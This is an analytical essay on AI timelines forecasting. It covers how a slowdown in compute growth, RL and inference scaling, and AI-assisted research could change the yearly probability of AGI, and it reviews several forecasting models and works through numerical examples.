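Developers might limit pretraining before a chip shortage does. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. If the laboratories adopted Pachocki's limits, base models could stop improving for much longer than six weeks while developers continued to expand RL. Capability scores from that period would measure how much RL and inference can add without better pretraining, though the supply of chips would still be growing.

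## Forecasting models and the yearly probability of AGI

Forecasting models extend the laboratories' short records into the 2030s using an assumption about how progress depends on compute. If progress depends on compute alone, a slowdown delays some milestones by several years. If AI also does research, much of the probability of AGI falls before the slowdown begins. None of the main models treats RL and inference as separate sources of progress, so estimating how much they could change the yearly probability of AGI requires a further calculation.

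### Why time horizons might grow only as fast as compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute (what it uses for training and experiments) also grew at a steady rate. They connect the two in four steps, measuring all growth on a logarithmic scale:

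1. Time horizon Y depends on effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then

   growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder. With E as the compute for experiments,

   growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

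   where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas become harder to find.
3. The growth of A can stay steady only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore,

   growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

4. If a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow as fast as the total. This gives

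   growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, γ must have stayed constant too. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times more training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. Ten times more compute for both training and experiments makes it 7.7 times as long, because the extra experiments also improve the algorithms.

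They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for the 80% success rate because that time horizon is shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after compute slows.

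### How well the assumptions have held

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in each family differ in compute but use the same algorithms. Time horizons followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic graph over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark.

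The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. If the remaining flattening is real, one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two. The test is fairly weak, because it covers only two model families and the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

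Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter much more, but the model assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms, so it can't represent AI speeding up its own development on a fixed stock of chips.

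The model counts RL as part of training compute but excludes the inference used to serve users. RL and longer thinking both contributed to the growth in time horizons that Whitfill and colleagues used to calibrate it. If some of that contribution was a one-off catch-up, future compute will extend time horizons less than they assume, and the delays will be longer than the model predicts. The delays will be shorter if customers keep paying for more inference on each task.

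Time horizons have since grown much faster than the model's seven-month trend. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, they doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, then made a big but unreliably measured jump at the start of 2026. The post *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, as the RL catch-up ended. By September 2026 there was little sign of a slowdown, but the best models' time horizons had passed 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

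The world's AI computing capacity did not grow faster over the same period, so time horizons have not grown strictly in proportion to compute. The forecast dates are also outdated. A month of work is about 167 hours, only 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If the recent four-month doublings continue, AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% success around the end of 2027, before the expected slowdown.

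A slowdown would then mostly delay progress on longer tasks. Suppose compute growth falls from 3x to 1.5x a year after AI has reached one-month tasks. By the formula, each doubling of task length would take about 11 months instead of four, and getting from one-month to one-year tasks would take 3.2 years instead of 1.2. Even a one-off gain from RL can therefore matter a great deal if it lets AI reach an important milestone before the slowdown.

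METR measures time horizons on clean, self-contained tasks in software and related fields. It compares the times humans take on these tasks to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a one-month time horizon would not mean that AI could replace an experienced employee for a month.

### A simple model of automated research

Thomas Kwa allows AI to do research in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His central equation is

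growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

- S is software efficiency, which raises what AI can do with a given amount of compute.
- L is the number of human researchers, and C is compute.
- f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. It rises with effective compute, C × S, along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.
- α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute, and β how quickly improvements become harder.

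In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. But Kwa gives labour only 12–35% of the weight in research. At the middle of his ranges, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research about 2.6 times as fast. Automation can therefore replace missing human researchers much more easily than missing chips.

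The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, even though Kwa assumes that growth in staff and compute slows. Human staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and 2x in 2030, and its growth then falls steadily to 1.25x in 2058. This slowdown is much milder than the one Todd describes. Kwa's compute growth would not fall to 1.5x, Todd's figure for 2029, until around 2049.

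Kwa's model has no separate term for RL, and he assumes that training and inference become more efficient at the same rate. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress "hits a wall". By this he means that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and laboratories find nothing new worth spending resources on. He counts RL and inference among the things laboratories have already scaled up, and thinks scaling up one or two more could keep progress going. Because he models progress in effective compute as smooth, whatever its source, the model can't show whether RL and inference would get AI past such a wall.

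### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed, with 33 parameters when Kwa compared the two. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the automated coder's arrival date in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* using three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers). All three gave similar dates.

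The forecasters trust uplift most. Their simplified model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that present uplift is 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. The full model also includes slower growth in compute and human labour, and the extra research done by AI.

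The revenue method links revenue to capability instead of to the date, so a slowdown in data-centre construction would also delay the forecast. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the method does not account for changes in profit margins or in the share of compute that goes to inference. If companies earned more by moving chips from training to serving customers, anyone using the method would wrongly attribute the extra revenue to better models.

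The AI Futures Project's model includes RL only as part of effective compute. The project acknowledges that it is "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines capability. In August it also began to simulate the training run needed before a better algorithm improves the leading model, and this change slowed its predicted takeoff somewhat.

The group's forecasts have moved quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

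Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that research at Anthropic had sped up. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for a company to prefer it to all human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

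If these forecasts are right, AI will take over research before chip supply slows. But a forecast that moves this far after one new and uncertain measurement depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as chips and people. Their condition is

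(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. The formula uses natural logarithms, so this equals about 6.5 points for each unit of log compute. Each additional index point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%, since 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15.

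Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI coding tools brought little measurable benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the threshold, and the true figure would be even lower if, as Cunningham and colleagues think, the engineers overestimated their gains. They also think the effect has been getting stronger, so progress could cross the threshold soon.

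Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point the product is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original improvement (1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5). But the loop only multiplies outside inputs, so if growth in chips and people halves, progress eventually halves too. To cancel that halving, the product would have to rise to 0.8, which would double the multiplier to 5.

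Cunningham and colleagues treat inference as an input to research. If AI researchers improve but laboratories can't run many more of them, a shortage of inference could limit the feedback. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The result depends on the share of the research budget that goes to inference, but no laboratory publishes that figure. By one estimate based on 2023 data, the gain in research effort per index point equals that share multiplied by 0.15–0.3. On that estimate, inference would have to take at least half of the budget to reach the threshold.

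RL is harder to include, because the laboratories have mostly not published its scaling laws. Cunningham and colleagues model a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up only some parts of research. If a chip runs a program at 50% of its maximum speed, better code can at most double the speed. If two steps of training cost the same and AI makes one free, the total cost halves, but only once. A laboratory could see very rapid progress during such a spurt, but the spurt would only delay the drop in the yearly probability of AGI.

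The feedback could also work mainly in areas with quick, automatic tests. AI progress would then accelerate in mathematics, coding and improving algorithms, but be slower in the less structured work that AGI also requires.

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose", but they don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) warns against using the speed of progress alone to judge the feedback. In its model, progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and it can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

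### What forecasters' odds imply

In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd gives very rough odds of 40% for a fast scenario in which AI has transformative effects within a few years, 30% for a medium scenario before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including progress that takes decades. He says each figure can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thinks this is too confident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors the model leaves out.

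In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 15% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 45% by the start of 2033. He thought slower progress was plausible because RL on a fixed pretrained model might bring diminishing returns, and RL scaling was too recent to be confident about. He has since come to expect faster progress. According to a summary of his 2026 post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, he now gives about a 30% chance by the end of 2028.

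These totals imply average yearly probabilities. If someone gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2035, half of the remaining 40% falls in those five years, an average of about 13% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.13). The table applies the same method to the other forecasts, counting Todd's fast scenario as the period up to the end of 2029 and his medium one as 2030–2035.

| Forecast | Average yearly probability in the first period | In the second period |
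|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, model with Halstead's parameters | 30% until 2030 | about 20% in 2030–2034 |
| Automated coder, Halstead's own view | 24% until 2030 | 13% in 2030–2034 |
| Todd's scenarios | 15% until 2030 | 11% in 2030–2035 |
| Full automation of AI research, Greenblatt in 2025 | 5% until 2029 | 10% in 2029–2032 |

Halstead's yearly probability falls by almost half. Todd writes that the yearly probability should decrease substantially, but his falls only slightly. Todd's medium scenario includes AI that is already close to doing research when compute slows, which keeps the probability up in the early 2030s. Greenblatt's yearly probability rises, because in 2025 he thought AI still needed several years of improvement before it could automate research. The forecasts are also for different milestones, and an automated coder is much less capable than AGI.

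As in Davidson's framework, the yearly probability of AGI can fall even if compute growth doesn't slow. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI is fairly easy, with a 25% yearly probability, and a 40% chance that it is hard, with a 2% yearly probability. The overall probability is 16% in the first year. After four years without AGI, the hard case has become more likely, and the yearly probability has fallen to 10%. Part of the drop in these forecasts may therefore come from learning that AGI is hard, which more RL or inference would not change.

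The AI Futures Project says its own distribution has a long tail of late dates partly because of slower growth in compute and labour. None of these forecasters says how much higher the tail would be with more RL or inference.

### A worked example

The following numbers illustrate how the two could affect the yearly probability. They are not a forecast. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the start of 2030. It needs between 0 and 9 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and every amount in that range is equally likely. Then

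yearly probability = growth in effective compute during the year / range left at the start of the year

Effective compute grew by 1.0 order of magnitude in 2029, with 10 orders of magnitude left in the range, so the yearly probability was 10%. Growth then falls to 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, close to the 0.34 that Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives if research compute grows 1.5x a year. At 0.36, progress that would take two years at the 2029 rate takes about five and a half, which is within Todd's range for a slowdown in both compute and the workforce.

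RL and inference scaling could add to this in two ways. In the delayed case, they add a one-off gain of 1.0 order of magnitude, spread evenly over 2030 and 2031. In the softened case, they add 0.2 orders of magnitude every year.

| | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 | Total for 2030–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown only | 10% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 24% |
| One-off gain (delayed drop) | 10% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 35% |
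| Lasting gain (softened drop) | 10% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 7.1% | 9.0% | 37% |

The percentages rise slowly after the slowdown because each year without AGI rules out part of the range. With the one-off gain, the probability falls by more than half in 2032. It stays slightly above the probability in the first row only because AI has already covered more of the range.

The one-off and lasting gains lead to almost the same total by the end of 2035, so up to then they differ mainly in timing. They are exactly equal at the end of 2034, since five years at 0.2 add up to 1.0. After that the lasting gain is larger, and by the end of 2040 the totals are 44%, 55% and 68%. The size of the remaining catch-up therefore matters most to someone concerned with the early 2030s, while planning for the 2040s depends more on the long-run rate.

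A one-off gain of 1.0 is plausible in size. It matches Epoch AI's estimate of what reasoning added to early models. Using up the 33-fold margin between the costs of AI and human work would give a gain of 1.1 to 1.3, at the exchange rate given earlier between inference and training.

A lasting gain of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is harder to get from RL alone. If RL compute grows 1.5x a year, the gain is equivalent to 0.11 orders of magnitude of pretraining a year on the more favourable estimate from OpenAI's models, and about 0.06 on Ord's. The 0.36 already includes part of this gain. To reach 0.2, developers would need better RL methods or faster research on algorithms.

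### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last three columns give the chance of AGI in 2030–2035.

| | Probability in 2030, slowdown only | Slowdown only | One-off gain | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.0% | 24% | 35% | 37% |
| Range of 0–5 orders of magnitude | 7.2% | 43% | 63% | 67% |
| Range of 0–15 | 2.4% | 14% | 21% | 22% |
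| Growth falls only to 0.6 a year | 6.7% | 40% | 51% | 53% |
| Growth falls to 0.18 a year | 2.0% | 12% | 23% | 25% |
| 30% chance that compute is not enough | 2.8% | 17% | 25% | 26% |

The width of the range strongly affects the totals but hardly changes the relative size of the drop. With a range of 0–5, for example, the yearly probability falls from 17% in 2029 to 7.2% in 2030. How much RL and inference could help depends more on the severity of the slowdown. The one-off gain raises the total by about a quarter if growth falls to 0.6, but almost doubles it if growth falls to 0.18.

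The last row allows for the possibility that AGI may require abilities that no amount of compute would bring with known methods, such as learning continually from experience. Scaling RL and inference would not help in that case. Each year without AGI makes it more likely that such an ability is missing, so the yearly probability on the slowdown-only path rises more slowly, from 2.8% in 2030 to 3.3% in 2035 instead of from 4.0% to 5.0%.

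AI-assisted research could have a larger effect than either gain. Suppose growth still falls to 0.36 in 2030, but AI then raises it by 20% each year. The yearly probability would rise from 4.0% in 2030 to 10.6% in 2034, slightly above its level before the slowdown, and the total for 2030–2035 would be 40%. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain such an acceleration without more chips and people.

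The example also counts every gain in effective compute equally, whether it makes a model better at mathematics or at running a long project. If only half of the one-off gain carried over to the abilities still needed for AGI, the total would be 30% instead of 35%. Capability trails compute by a year or more, so the drop would arrive later and more gradually than in the table.

If AGI has not arrived by 2030, that will be evidence that RL, inference scaling and AI-assisted research cannot speed up progress lastingly. Suppose there is now a 50% chance that they can, and that AGI arrives by 2030 with 70% probability if they can and 30% if they can't. If AGI has still not arrived by 2030, the chance that they can falls to 30%. The slowdown matters most in the futures where these methods have already disappointed, so forecasts based on their success today would be somewhat too optimistic about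 how much they would help then.
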